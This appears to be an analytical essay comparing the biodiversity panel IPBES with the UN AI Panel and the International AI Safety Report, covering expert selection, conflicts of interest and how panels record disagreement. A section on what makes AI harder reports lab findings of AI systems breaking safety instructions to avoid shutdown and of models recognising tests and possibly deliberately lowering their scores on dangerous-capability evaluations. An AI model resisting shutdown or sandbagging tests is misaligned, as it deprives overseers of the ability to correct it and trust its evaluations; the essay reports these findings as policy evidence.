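# What an AI Risk Panel Can Learn from IPBES about Plural Evidence and Expert Disagreement

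## The biodiversity panel and the AI panels

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is a body of nearly 150 member governments that commissions experts to review existing knowledge of nature and its benefits to people. These benefits, called "ecosystem services", range from clean water to the pollination of crops. Governments founded IPBES in 2012. Its main product is the assessment, a structured expert judgement of existing knowledge that informs policy without prescribing it. IPBES does no field research.

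Two bodies now do comparable work on artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in August 2025. A separate group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Both have to inform governments about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale, including loss of human control over AI systems. Informed people's estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude (for example, one in ten versus one in a thousand), and governments would need very different policies depending on which estimate is right. Governments may never learn of this disagreement if a panel publishes only what all its members can sign, but a panel that publishes every opinion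 it receives hasn't assessed any of them.

IPBES never faced that exact dispute. But for over a decade it has had to write agreed reports from field studies, Indigenous knowledge and rival ideas of why nature matters, despite large gaps in the data and with government representatives present. Some of its procedures have visibly failed in that time.

### How IPBES works

The founders of IPBES modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an earlier global study of ecosystems. In its guide for assessment authors, IPBES explains that they wanted a new body because unsustainable practices threaten many of nature's benefits. Policies to correct those practices often gain from a legitimate and credible link to science, including a stated level of confidence in the available knowledge. Grading experts' confidence was therefore part of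 IPBES's work from the start.

Three bodies run the organisation. The fullest recent account of them is an external review, the *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* by Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025). The Plenary, the meeting of all member governments, sets the work programme, rules and budget. It decides substantive matters by consensus, so one determined delegation can delay the others. Ninety-seven members, roughly two-thirds, registered for the December 2024 session. Indigenous networks and other non-governmental groups attend as observers and do not take part in decisions.

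The Bureau has ten members and handles administration, money and relations with the regions. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel has 25 members, five from each of the UN's five regions, and it oversees the scientific work and selects the authors. Stott and colleagues found that, in practice, Bureau members also expect to work on scientific matters, and people can misunderstand who is ultimately responsible for what. A secretariat in Bonn supports this work, and each assessment has its own small temporary staff. The authors are unpaid.

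An assessment passes through four stages.

1. *Request and scoping.* Governments, UN bodies and the biodiversity treaties send in requests. The Plenary decides which to take up, and a scoping document fixes the questions.
2. *Expert evaluation.* Authors from many disciplines and regions read the scientific literature, reports from outside the journals, and Indigenous and local knowledge. They may re-analyse existing data and models. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts.
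3. *Approval.* The authors bring a short version, the summary for policymakers, to the Plenary, where governments approve it line by line.
4. *Use.* Treaty bodies, national governments and others take up the findings, or don't.

Governments are therefore responsible for the first and third stages, and experts for the second. Nobody in particular is responsible for the fourth, and Stott and colleagues were least satisfied with that stage. The Convention on Biological Diversity has a set procedure for turning IPBES findings into decisions, but many national users lack the staff to work out what a global report means for their own country. An assessment's temporary staff also disbands six months after governments adopt the summary, just when people begin to ask questions about it.

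Three assessments tested the method in different ways. The Global Assessment (2019) covered the state of nature worldwide and built on earlier regional assessments. The Values Assessment (2022), which IPBES calls methodological, reviewed the different ways people value nature and the methods for studying those values. The Business and Biodiversity Assessment (2026) covered how companies affect nature and depend on it, and followed a shortened "fast-track" timetable. One of its key messages is that all businesses do both, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). Down To Earth's *IPBES 12 global biodiversity meeting begins at Manchester* reported that the Plenary will consider a second global assessment in 2028, nine years after the first.

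### The 2025 review as evidence

Much of the evidence on how well the IPBES procedures work comes from that same midterm review, so its design matters. The Bureau and the Expert Panel first carried out an internal review and reported in December 2024. Twelve outside experts, all volunteers, then worked from March to October 2025. They surveyed IPBES's audiences online and accepted 195 of the 249 responses as valid. They held interviews and focus groups with more than 110 people, including assessment authors, holders of Indigenous and local knowledge, government contacts and staff of the biodiversity treaties. They also read the literature, observed meetings, and used AI tools to transcribe and code the interviews, with human reviewers checking the results.

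Stott and colleagues acknowledge that they had little time and no pay, worked mostly in English, and heard too little from some groups, particularly Pacific island states.

The survey went to people who already deal with IPBES, and answering was voluntary, so a high score partly reflects who chose to reply. When 83 per cent of 144 respondents agree that the Expert Panel oversees the science appropriately, that is decent evidence that people near the process are satisfied, but it can't show whether an assessment was accurate. IPBES members also nominated the reviewers, who were thus independent of the staff but owed their places to the governments that own the institution. For both reasons, the complaints in the review probably deserve more weight than the praise, since people with a stake in IPBES had less reason to complain than to praise it.

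The review ends with 35 recommendations. In February 2026 the Plenary asked the Bureau and the Expert Panel for a costed plan to carry them out, as IISD's *IPBES launches business and biodiversity assessment* reported, and postponed considering that plan until its next session. So the recommendations are informed proposals that have no track record yet.

### Who controls the AI reports

Governments have no power to approve either AI body's reports line by line. The UN General Assembly set up the UN AI Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs as they see fit. Like IPBES authors, they synthesise existing research. They may not deal with military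 AI. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The United States objected, and the Inquirer reported that its representative refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies and complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

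Once appointed, the UN AI Panel's members do not answer to a body like the IPBES Plenary. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts the dispute over this arrangement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to give administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. The richer countries opposed any such channel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that leaves open how the Panel should make its own rules. The Panel has therefore had to improvise on matters that the Plenary settled for IPBES.

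The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI split into seven working groups, met online more than 60 times and in person once for three days, and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. A full annual report is due in 2027. It will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York that May, according to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". That wording is the Panel's own, since the General Assembly's resolution asks for evidence-based assessments and does not mention disagreement. The duty to document disagreement therefore rests on the members' reading of their task, and future members could read it differently. The report's disclaimer, by contrast, emphasizes agreement. It presents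 the content as "a broad consensus" that no member need endorse in full, without identifying the points on which members held back.

Ressa told the General Assembly in June that when 40 scientists must agree, they build toward the centre, and that what governments receive is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Her warning is fair but one-sided, because building toward the centre also moderates the views of members who think the dangers are exaggerated. A reader of the agreed text can't tell how much each side gave up.

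The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject and a far stronger chair. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it after the Bletchley summit and still supplies part of the secretariat. The rules for the first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Nominees of some thirty countries and several international organisations sit on an advisory panel that comments on drafts. They can't block anything, but a nominee who still disagrees at the end may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The same rules require the writers to acknowledge "where and why" experts disagree, which is a clearer instruction than the General Assembly gave its own Panel.

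The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrows its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN AI Panel's broader report. The team also publishes updates between editions, such as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short paper on new capabilities and their implications for risk.

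These two bodies are less separate than their mandates suggest. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the UN AI Panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN AI Panel's preliminary report also cites the Safety Report for several of its claims. Governments should therefore give agreement between the two less weight than they would give two independent findings.

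### What biodiversity does not prepare a panel for

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying at the report's launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The statement is true and worth making, but it does not help settle how likely such harm is, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million can both agree with it. Better procedure could help with this, but several features of AI make the job harder than anything IPBES has had to do.

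One difference is the shortage of past cases. People have measured a good part of the loss of species and forests, though unevenly, and IPBES projections of further loss start from that record. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, only evidence of related problems. The UN AI Panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that cases of AI agents violating instructions are accumulating. It also reports that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to make a bioengineered agent, while the actual extent of that danger remains poorly understood. Experts disagree about how far such findings are from a catastrophe. IPBES also uses scenarios and models of futures nobody has seen, but its modellers can at least test their models against past losses.

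AI also changes too fast for the IPBES calendar. An IPBES assessment takes about three years, according to Oweke. The UN AI Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held, task length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports and 35- to 500-fold over a three-year assessment. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. A finding about what AI systems cannot do may be wrong by the time a committee approves it. One advantage of this speed is that a panel can often check this year's short-range forecasts before it writes next year's report.

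AI test results can also be hard to interpret, because some models can recognise when they are being tested. The UN AI Panel warns that a model could deliberately lower its score on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without being instructed to. Ecologists have trouble counting fish, but they don't have to account for deliberate distortion by the animals they study.

The companies under assessment hold most of the best evidence. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. They largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and although the law compels some disclosure, government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. In the UN AI Panel's words, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies also hold data about their effects on nature, but a biologist can usually survey a cleared forest without the company's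 help. Unless the developer grants access, outsiders can test a released AI model only from the outside and cannot test an unreleased one at all. Many of the people who know these systems best therefore work for the firms that build them, which makes choosing panel members unusually awkward.

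## Choosing the experts and managing their interests

An AI panel has to decide which experts to admit, and on what terms, before it writes anything. IPBES has a detailed procedure for choosing authors, and it has completed enough assessments to show where that procedure falls short.

### How IPBES picks its authors

Once the Plenary has requested an assessment, the chair of IPBES calls for nominations and explains which disciplines the chapters need. Governments and observer organisations can nominate experts. According to the IPBES guide, each nominee submits an application, a CV and a conflict-of-interest form through a web portal, and the nominating government or organisation must then approve the nomination. The secretariat keeps lists of the nominees, which member governments and other interested parties can see.

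The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel selects experts from these lists only after the scope of the assessment is final. Government nominees should fill 80 per cent of the places and organisations' nominees the other 20 per cent. The Expert Panel must also seek a mix of natural scientists, social scientists, humanities scholars and experts in Indigenous and local knowledge, a spread of developed and developing countries, and gender balance. Its own members may become authors, but must resign from the Expert Panel when they accept.

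| Role | Task | Who chooses | Expected working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-chair | Oversees the whole report and its summary | Expert Panel, from nominees | 25–30% |
| Coordinating lead author | Runs one chapter | Expert Panel, from nominees | 20% |
| Lead author | Writes sections of a chapter | Expert Panel, from nominees | 15% |
| Contributing author | Supplies text, data or graphs for part of a chapter | The chapter's lead authors, without nomination | Not fixed |
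| Review editor | Checks how authors handle review comments and controversies, and drafts nothing | Expert Panel, from nominees | Not fixed |

If the selected team lacks a region, a gender or a kind of expertise, the co-chairs and coordinating lead authors look for more people, who then go through nomination retroactively. The Expert Panel approves the additions.

An AI panel could learn from the last two roles in the table. Review editors must make sure that the text adequately reflects "genuine controversies", although the authors keep responsibility for the final wording and the guide tells review editors not to impose changes. Someone outside the writing team is therefore responsible for checking that minority views are represented. When Bengio described the UN AI Panel's working methods to the General Assembly, he mentioned group facilitators and an editorial group, but nobody with that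 responsibility.

Contributing authors don't normally fill in IPBES's conflict-of-interest form, which is a weakness in how it handles interests. This is tolerable when a botanist supplies a graph, but if an AI panel copied the practice, a company's employee could write the paragraph on that company's safety tests without declaring the connection.

### Who is missing from IPBES

The Expert Panel is supposed to select for diversity but is not very diverse itself. Stott and colleagues report that 24 of its 25 members have a natural science background and two, including at least one of those 24, have expertise in Indigenous and local knowledge. Seventeen members are men, as are nine of the ten Bureau members. The panel looks much narrower than the community around it, since only 55 per cent of the people who answered IPBES's stakeholder survey in 2025 had a natural science background.

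In the midterm review's survey, about 60 per cent of respondents agreed that the nomination and selection of experts are transparent, balanced and inclusive, and slightly fewer were satisfied with the inclusion of the social sciences and humanities. In the same survey, 89 per cent credited IPBES with scientific independence and credibility, so many people who think well of the institution evidently have doubts about how it picks its experts.

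Research on the authors supports the same conclusion. According to Stott and colleagues' summary, McElwee (2025) found that overall gender balance had improved but that senior roles such as coordinating lead author remained unbalanced. Lambertucci and colleagues (2025) and Wiegleb and Bruns (2025) were more concerned that the chosen authors' regions and disciplines often did not match the topics they had to assess, and that there were too few social scientists, humanities scholars and people with local perspectives.

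Much of the imbalance among experts probably arises before the Expert Panel sees any names. Each government has a "national focal point", an official who handles IPBES business and finds people to nominate. Some have a national network to help them, while others have little time or money for the task. Stakeholders named lack of financial support as the main obstacle to taking part, followed by competing work. A balanced team can also become unbalanced as busy authors withdraw, and the fast-track timetable leaves little time to restore the balance.

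The Expert Panel's regional balance is exact because the rules fix it at five seats per region. For discipline and gender, IPBES has only aims, and it has missed them. Stott and colleagues made the diversity of the Expert Panel and of the authors two of their eleven priorities, but IPBES's record gives little reason to expect much change as long as both remain aims.

### How the UN chose its forty

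The United Nations let people nominate themselves. Under its *Open Call for Candidates*, they needed only to fill in a form and email a CV of up to three pages, in English, by 31 October 2025. Applicants came from more than 140 countries. The UN considered government nominations but did not require them.

The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the General Assembly approved the resulting list by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the Panel but was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving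 an expert Russia had nominated.

An open call avoids the bottleneck of the focal points, and the UN chose nearly equal numbers of men and women. But its selection process was more opaque than that of IPBES. About one applicant in 65 succeeded, and the UN's *FAQ* gives the criteria and the totals but doesn't explain how the reviewers compared candidates. IPBES members can at least see who else was considered. The American complaint about transparency therefore has some substance, whatever its motive.

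IPBES also settles the questions before looking for people who can answer them, whereas the UN appointed 40 people who then decided what to ask. Bengio told the General Assembly that members ranked and chose the working groups where they felt best placed to contribute. That was quick, but a group formed this way has only the expertise its members happen to bring.

### Interests and money

Members of the UN AI Panel must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. At the General Assembly's briefing in June 2026, the European Union's delegate asked how this works in practice, since many members have ties to large technology companies and AI laboratories. Ressa answered that disclosure is continuous, that the Panel strictly limits who can enter its meetings and see its documents, and that members raise any concern about undue influence among themselves (United Nations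 transcript). The rules are sensible, but nobody outside the Panel can check how well they work.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues made that objection in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), a week after the report came out. The report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with its roots in technology wealth. It gives no amounts or conditions, doesn't separate money from help in kind, and doesn't include any individual member's declaration of interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they object that the public has to take the Panel's independence on trust.

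Tucker and colleagues point to three models for handling experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to publish all declarations and also set up a standing committee, with rules on when members must step aside. The article discloses that Dignum, a co-author, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that the publisher has received Omidyar money.

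There is no sign that the UN has published the declarations since then. In a later account, *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. If so, the Panel had a real check from the start, similar to the IPCC's confidential one. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after an investigation into the Panel's links with donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Acknowledging conflicts goes further than naming donors, but readers still can't look up what any member has declared.

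A decent argument for confidential review is that people may disclose more when they know strangers won't read it. This argument is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because a small number of firms and funders pay for much of the field and readers need to know which of them pays whom. Publishing each member's employer, shareholdings and main research funders would probably meet most of that need without exposing members' private lives.

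The Panel also needs money. Bengio told the General Assembly that the members' meeting in Madrid had been vital to the report, and he appealed for contributions to fund more meetings. Spain, one of the named funders, had offered to host that first meeting. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions so that no government's support is tied to a particular output. IPBES is not obviously better off, since it also depends on a limited set of donors. Stott and colleagues advise it to seek private money too, with safeguards.

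The secretariat raises a related problem, because the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate, helped screen the members and now supports their work. Governments did not want that office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies, Oweke writes in the article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The office's head now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the science. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work, and putting one in writing would take little effort.

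### Whether balance on paper means balance of opinion

The selection criteria for the UN AI Panel cover expertise, discipline, region, gender and level of development, but not candidates' beliefs about catastrophic risk. There is little reason to think that the listed traits indicate those beliefs. Ressa told the General Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that members from different countries found it easy to agree on most issues. Perhaps the evidence on those issues is clear. But the dispute over catastrophic risk, which divides computer scientists with much the same training, may also not follow nationality.

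Region does affect priorities. Ressa described developing countries as speaking strongly for AI's opportunities, and India's delegate asked the Panel not to focus solely on risk. Still, people who agree on the odds of a catastrophe can disagree about whether a report should lead with it.

A panel can include a minority view that is missing from one of its working groups. Suppose that one qualified expert in ten holds the view. Forty people drawn at random would include at least one such expert more than 98 per cent of the time, but a working group of six (about the average if 40 members split into seven groups) would have none slightly more than half the time. Members also choose their groups, which could make matters worse, because someone who thinks catastrophic risk is overblown has less reason to join the group that writes about it. The UN AI Panel reduced this problem by opening every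 group's drafts and meetings to all members, though members could use this access only if they had the time.

There are two reasons to select experts partly because they disagree. A panel that has to document disagreement needs members who can state each side's argument as its holders would, and opponents seldom do that well. Governments would also learn more from the panel's agreement, because a finding about AI agents signed by both a known sceptic and a known pessimist is much better evidence than one signed by two people who already thought alike.

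There are serious objections to choosing experts by opinion. Somebody would have to sort them, and in the UN that would mean officials or governments, who would soon lobby for their preferred sceptics. Members who hold a seat because of a view may feel bound to defend it, which defeats the purpose of serving in a personal capacity. Giving equal numbers of seats to camps of unequal size would make a fringe position look as if half the field held it. Sorting also favours people with loud, settled opinions over those who are unsure, although being unsure may be the most reasonable position.

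These objections apply more to quotas than to checking for missing positions. A panel could choose its members on merit and then check, as IPBES does for regions and disciplines, whether any position with serious support in the research literature is unrepresented. If so, an outside contributor or a review editor could fill the gap without a new seat. The UN AI Panel may consult outside experts informally, and Bengio has said that it might set up a mechanism for doing so. The hard part is deciding which positions have serious support, and members will disagree about that too.

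### Public positions and industry ties

A strong public opinion and a job at an AI company need different treatment, though people often see them as the same kind of bias. A published opinion is already in the open, and its holder may have reached it by studying the evidence. Barring everyone with a known view on catastrophic risk would exclude many of the people who have thought about it longest. A salary or shareholding creates an incentive that doesn't depend on the evidence, and readers can't allow for it unless they know about it.

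Bengio is the obvious test case because he co-chairs the Panel and is well known for his concern about catastrophic risk. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that this outlook shapes how the report defines AI and draws attention away from the people who build and control it. Tucker and colleagues make the point more carefully. They do not doubt anyone's integrity, but they note that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe resembles the research agendas of some prominent members, and that the Panel has not explained how it ranked its topics. In the Panel's defence, Ressa has different concerns, and any of the 40 people who drafted the text could challenge the wording. A published explanation of how the Panel chose its priorities would answer the criticism better than a less opinionated co-chair would.

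Bengio also has institutional interests, and Kahl sets them out fairly. A British research programme on AI alignment awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded and helps to lead, while he sat on the programme's advisory board. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no part in choosing grants, but it did not answer when asked what interests the board's members had declared and what recusal rules applied. The money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally, and Kahl stresses that he is questioning the institutions rather than accusing Bengio. He worries that each body checks its own decision and nobody checks how one person's roles interact. The UN AI Panel could address its part of this problem by asking members to declare their posts on other advisory bodies and any related funding.

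Oweke counted four of the 40 members with primary posts at large American technology firms, some of which have faced accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. Even an honest employee may not be free to say what they know. It is also unclear which way an industry tie would bias a member. A firm may want its products to look safe, but the same critic in Tech Policy Press calls warnings of catastrophe "free advertising" for the industry because they make the technology sound so powerful. Readers therefore can't correct for the tie by adjusting everything an industry member says in one direction.

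Excluding experts with industry ties would deprive the Panel of knowledge it can hardly get elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed admitting up to three of them per working group and giving companies and civil society separate advisory councils. The cap is a good idea, but three is too many for the Panel the UN later created, where three people could make up half a group. One per group would be safer. Recusal has limits here too, since an employee of a leading developer who stepped aside from every passage touching the firm's interests would have little left to work on. It would be more practical to let such members supply and explain evidence, under their own names and with their declarations of interest published, while other people draft the findings about their employers.

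## Agreeing on terms when experts hold different values

Once chosen, a panel's members have to agree on terms, and their choice can favour one side before anyone has looked at the evidence. In IPBES, the long argument was over how to describe nature's worth. An economist may value a wetland for the flood damage it prevents, a conservationist may value it for its birds, and a family living beside it may value it because their ancestors lived there too. All of them can accept the same map and bird count. But if an assessment describes the wetland only as a provider of services, that description largely favours the economist's view from the start.

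### From "services" to "contributions"

In 2013, IPBES approved its conceptual framework, an agreed picture of how people and nature affect each other. Every assessment uses the framework's categories. *Nature's contributions to people* (Hill, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) lists six: nature; assets people have made, such as technology, education and money; institutions and other indirect causes of change; direct causes of change; what people get from nature; and a good quality of life. Suppose a government subsidises palm oil. Farmers clear forest to plant oil palms, the forest's insects disappear, nearby orchards bear less fruit, and people eat worse. Each of these steps belongs to a different category, and the beehives a richer farmer might hire to make up the loss count as assets people have made.

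The boxes in the IPBES framework are deliberately broad. One author can take "nature" to mean species and ecosystems and another can take it to mean Mother Earth, and they can still work on the same chapter. *Enabling the IPBES conceptual framework to work across knowledge boundaries* (Dunkley, Baker and colleagues, 2018) argues that IPBES put so much weight on letting people interpret the framework freely that it neglected what the various groups needed in order to use it, and that it forced a consensus. Agreed terms can become too vague to use when they are made broad enough for everyone to accept.

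Most of the disagreement was over the box for what people get from nature, which the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had called "ecosystem services". *Assessing nature's contributions to people* (Díaz, Pascual and colleagues, *Science*, January 2018) explained why IPBES had changed the name. It largely accepted the old definition, which was broad, but criticized the research that followed. Ecologists measured services as a flow from a stock of natural capital, and economists put a price on the flow. Many social scientists and Indigenous people saw no place for themselves in this research and stayed away, which narrowed it further. Some came to oppose the whole idea because they feared it would turn nature into a commodity.

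"Nature's contributions to people" covers all of living nature's effects on people's quality of life, both good ones, such as food and clean water, and bad ones, such as disease and attacks by predators. The same carnivore can benefit people by keeping down wild grazing animals and harm them by killing sheep. The older scheme had a separate class of "cultural" services, which Díaz and colleagues dropped. They argued that everything people get from nature is partly cultural, including food, which carries meaning as well as supplying calories.

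IPBES authors can use the new term in two ways. Under what Díaz and colleagues call the generalizing perspective, authors sort contributions into 18 categories that should apply anywhere. The categories fall into three overlapping groups: material (such as food), non-material (such as inspiration) and regulating (such as pollination). Under the context-specific perspective, a community describes its relations with nature in its own terms, without having to fit them into the 18 categories. During the IPBES assessment of pollination, holders of local knowledge described practices of care, such as looking after pollinators' nesting places in forests, and ties of mutual obligation with totem species. These accounts fitted the 18 categories badly, but in the assessment of Europe and Central Asia, authors could place most of the local accounts without much difficulty.

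### The objections and the reply

Braat (2018), the editor-in-chief of *Ecosystem Services*, criticised the article by Díaz and colleagues in *Five reasons why the Science publication “Assessing nature’s contributions to people” would not have been accepted in Ecosystem Services*, and advised readers to forget the article quickly. He pointed out that people had long used phrases like "nature's contributions to people" to explain ecosystem services to outsiders, so IPBES had taken an existing definition and made it the name. The field also already called "negative contributions" disservices. He noted that Díaz and colleagues gave no evidence for their claim that policymakers would be more likely to use the new approach. To the criticism that social science was missing, he replied that more than half of the roughly 650 papers in his journal from 2012 to 2017 dealt with social aspects. Maes,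 Burkhard and Geneletti (2018), in *Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values*, also defended the older concept.

Braat's complaint about evidence was fair, although he had an obvious stake in a term that was printed on the cover of his journal. His own figures supported him less well on one point, since he could claim only a "small but increasing number" of papers on Indigenous knowledge.

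Kenter (2018), in *IPBES*, thought the wider IPBES framework was a clear improvement but that the new name, "contributions to people", wasted it. The name still describes a one-way flow from nature to people, although many landscapes depend on what people do for them, such as herding or cutting back trees. It also still presents nature as a means to human ends. Kenter even preferred the word "service", because a service meets somebody's need, while a contribution may be something nobody asked for. A company could protect a patch of rainforest in a way that local people did not want and still claim to have delivered a contribution. He wanted IPBES to put people's values at the centre, under plain headings taken from earlier philosophical work: living *from* nature, *in* it and *with* it.

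Three years later, Hill, Díaz and colleagues argued in their primer that the term was not just another name for ecosystem services. They said that the new groups overlap by design, culture is not a separate group, and a contribution need not come from a whole ecosystem. The new scheme keeps ecosystem services as one culture's perspective. But Hill and colleagues also conceded that most of the old categories fit well into the 18 new ones, that the term is human-centred by definition, and that the 18 categories describe one-way flows. The Global Assessment, the IPBES report with the widest scope, used those categories, so Kenter's complaint held for it.

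The critics had the stronger argument about wording, because IPBES's real addition was the context-specific perspective, which it could have added under the old name. The best defence of the new name is that if people refuse to join an assessment of "services", changing the word is an easy way to include them. IPBES's executive secretary, Anne Larigauderie, made a modest claim of this sort in Future Earth's *Not Just Commodities*, where she called the term an "evolution of and complement to" ecosystem services. Díaz and colleagues predicted wider participation and better uptake but measured neither, so it is hard to say whether the change was worth the quarrel.

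Kenter and many others later co-authored the 2023 *Nature* paper that presented the results of the Values Assessment. The assessment uses the three headings he had recommended, along with a fourth.

### How the Values Assessment sorts values

The Values Assessment gave up looking for one word that everybody could accept and set out a typology, meaning an ordered list of kinds. Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022), in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment*, separate several things that people run together when they talk about "values":

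- *Worldviews* are the lenses through which people see the world, for instance with humans at the centre or with humans as one kind of being among many. The assessment places knowledge systems, such as science or Indigenous knowledge, at the same level.
- *Broad values* are life goals and moral principles, such as justice, freedom or responsibility.
- *Specific values* are judgements about why nature matters in a particular situation. They are instrumental if nature is a means to something else, intrinsic if it matters regardless of people, and relational if what matters is the relationship itself, such as care for a place.
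- *Indicators* are the measures that stand for all this in a report. They may be biophysical (hectares), monetary, or socio-cultural.

Four "life frames" cut across these levels. A person living *from* a river values the fish as food. Someone living *with* the river thinks the fish have a right to thrive whether or not anyone eats them. People living *in* the river's landscape see the river as part of where they belong, and people living *as* nature see it as sacred or as a relative. The same person can hold several of these views at once, and Pascual and colleagues state that none is inherently better than another.

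A decision-maker then has to know whether the values at stake can be added together. Sometimes they can, as when a ministry compares the cost of a road with its economic benefits in the same currency. Other values are compatible but don't share a unit, so planners can overlay maps to see where a gain in timber means a loss of recreation. Still others are incommensurable, as when a mine would create jobs but destroy a sacred site, and there is no rate for trading one against the other. The summary advises governments to consider such values in parallel, for instance through respectful discussion with the people affected.

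An official can use this part of the typology to see that a cost-benefit figure for the mine is incomplete, and why a better estimate of the number of jobs would not complete it.

### What the studies measured, and who used them

The assessment also reviewed how researchers measure these values in practice. It found more than 50 methods and sorted them into four families by where their information comes from: nature itself, what people say, what people do, or a combination. From a pool of about 79,000 studies, it sampled work published between 2010 and 2020 and examined 1,163 studies closely.

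In practice, the studies were much narrower than the typology. About 74 per cent looked at instrumental values, more than looked at relational or intrinsic ones, and fewer than 10 per cent dealt with more than one life frame. While 44 per cent reported involving stakeholders, usually to supply data, only 2 per cent consulted them about the findings and 1 per cent involved them at every step. Fewer than 1 per cent kept different values separate and used deliberation to consider them in parallel. So for the hardest cases, such as the mine and the sacred site, the summary recommends a procedure that researchers have rarely tried.

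Fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies report being used in a policy decision. That figure probably understates real use, because studies often appear before the decisions they might inform and officials rarely tell journals which articles they have read. Even if the true share were several times higher, most of these studies would still have had no visible effect.

A shortage of methods does not explain this. Unai Pascual, one of the assessment's chairs, said that governments' "willingness or ability" to apply them is scarce, according to Future Earth's *A "Values Crisis" Underpins the Coupled Biodiversity and Climate Emergency* (2023). *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* (Pascual, Balvanera, Anderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) drew on more than 50,000 publications, policy documents and Indigenous and local sources. It lists among the barriers powerful interests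 supported by existing norms and legal rules, such as property rights. A better vocabulary does not give governments a reason to overrule those interests.

### Why typologies end arguments

IPBES was regularly using typologies well before the Values Assessment. Montana (2017) studied this practice in *Accommodating consensus and diversity in environmental knowledge production*. He interviewed 17 experts and administrators, sat in on three Plenary sessions and two smaller meetings, and spent four months at the secretariat. At one meeting, experts writing an assessment of models and scenarios could not agree on what a model was. One suggested that somebody would have to impose a definition, which probably none of them would like, and another answered, "or, we need a typology of models".

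Montana calls the result "closure". People negotiate, accept a decision as the group's own and write it down, and then the work can go on. They don't have to agree. In the Plenary, consensus only means that nobody formally objects. A typology makes closure easier because each camp finds its own view in the list and doesn't have to give way. The drawback, in Montana's account, is that a view usually gets onto the list only if someone in the room argues for it, so it matters more who takes part.

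The Values Assessment appeared five years after his article and is a good test of it. Its typology did settle that relational and intrinsic values count as values. Governments approved that text, so a delegation that wants to dismiss a sacred site as mere sentiment now has to argue against language its own government agreed to. The typology also settled that some values can't be added into a single total.

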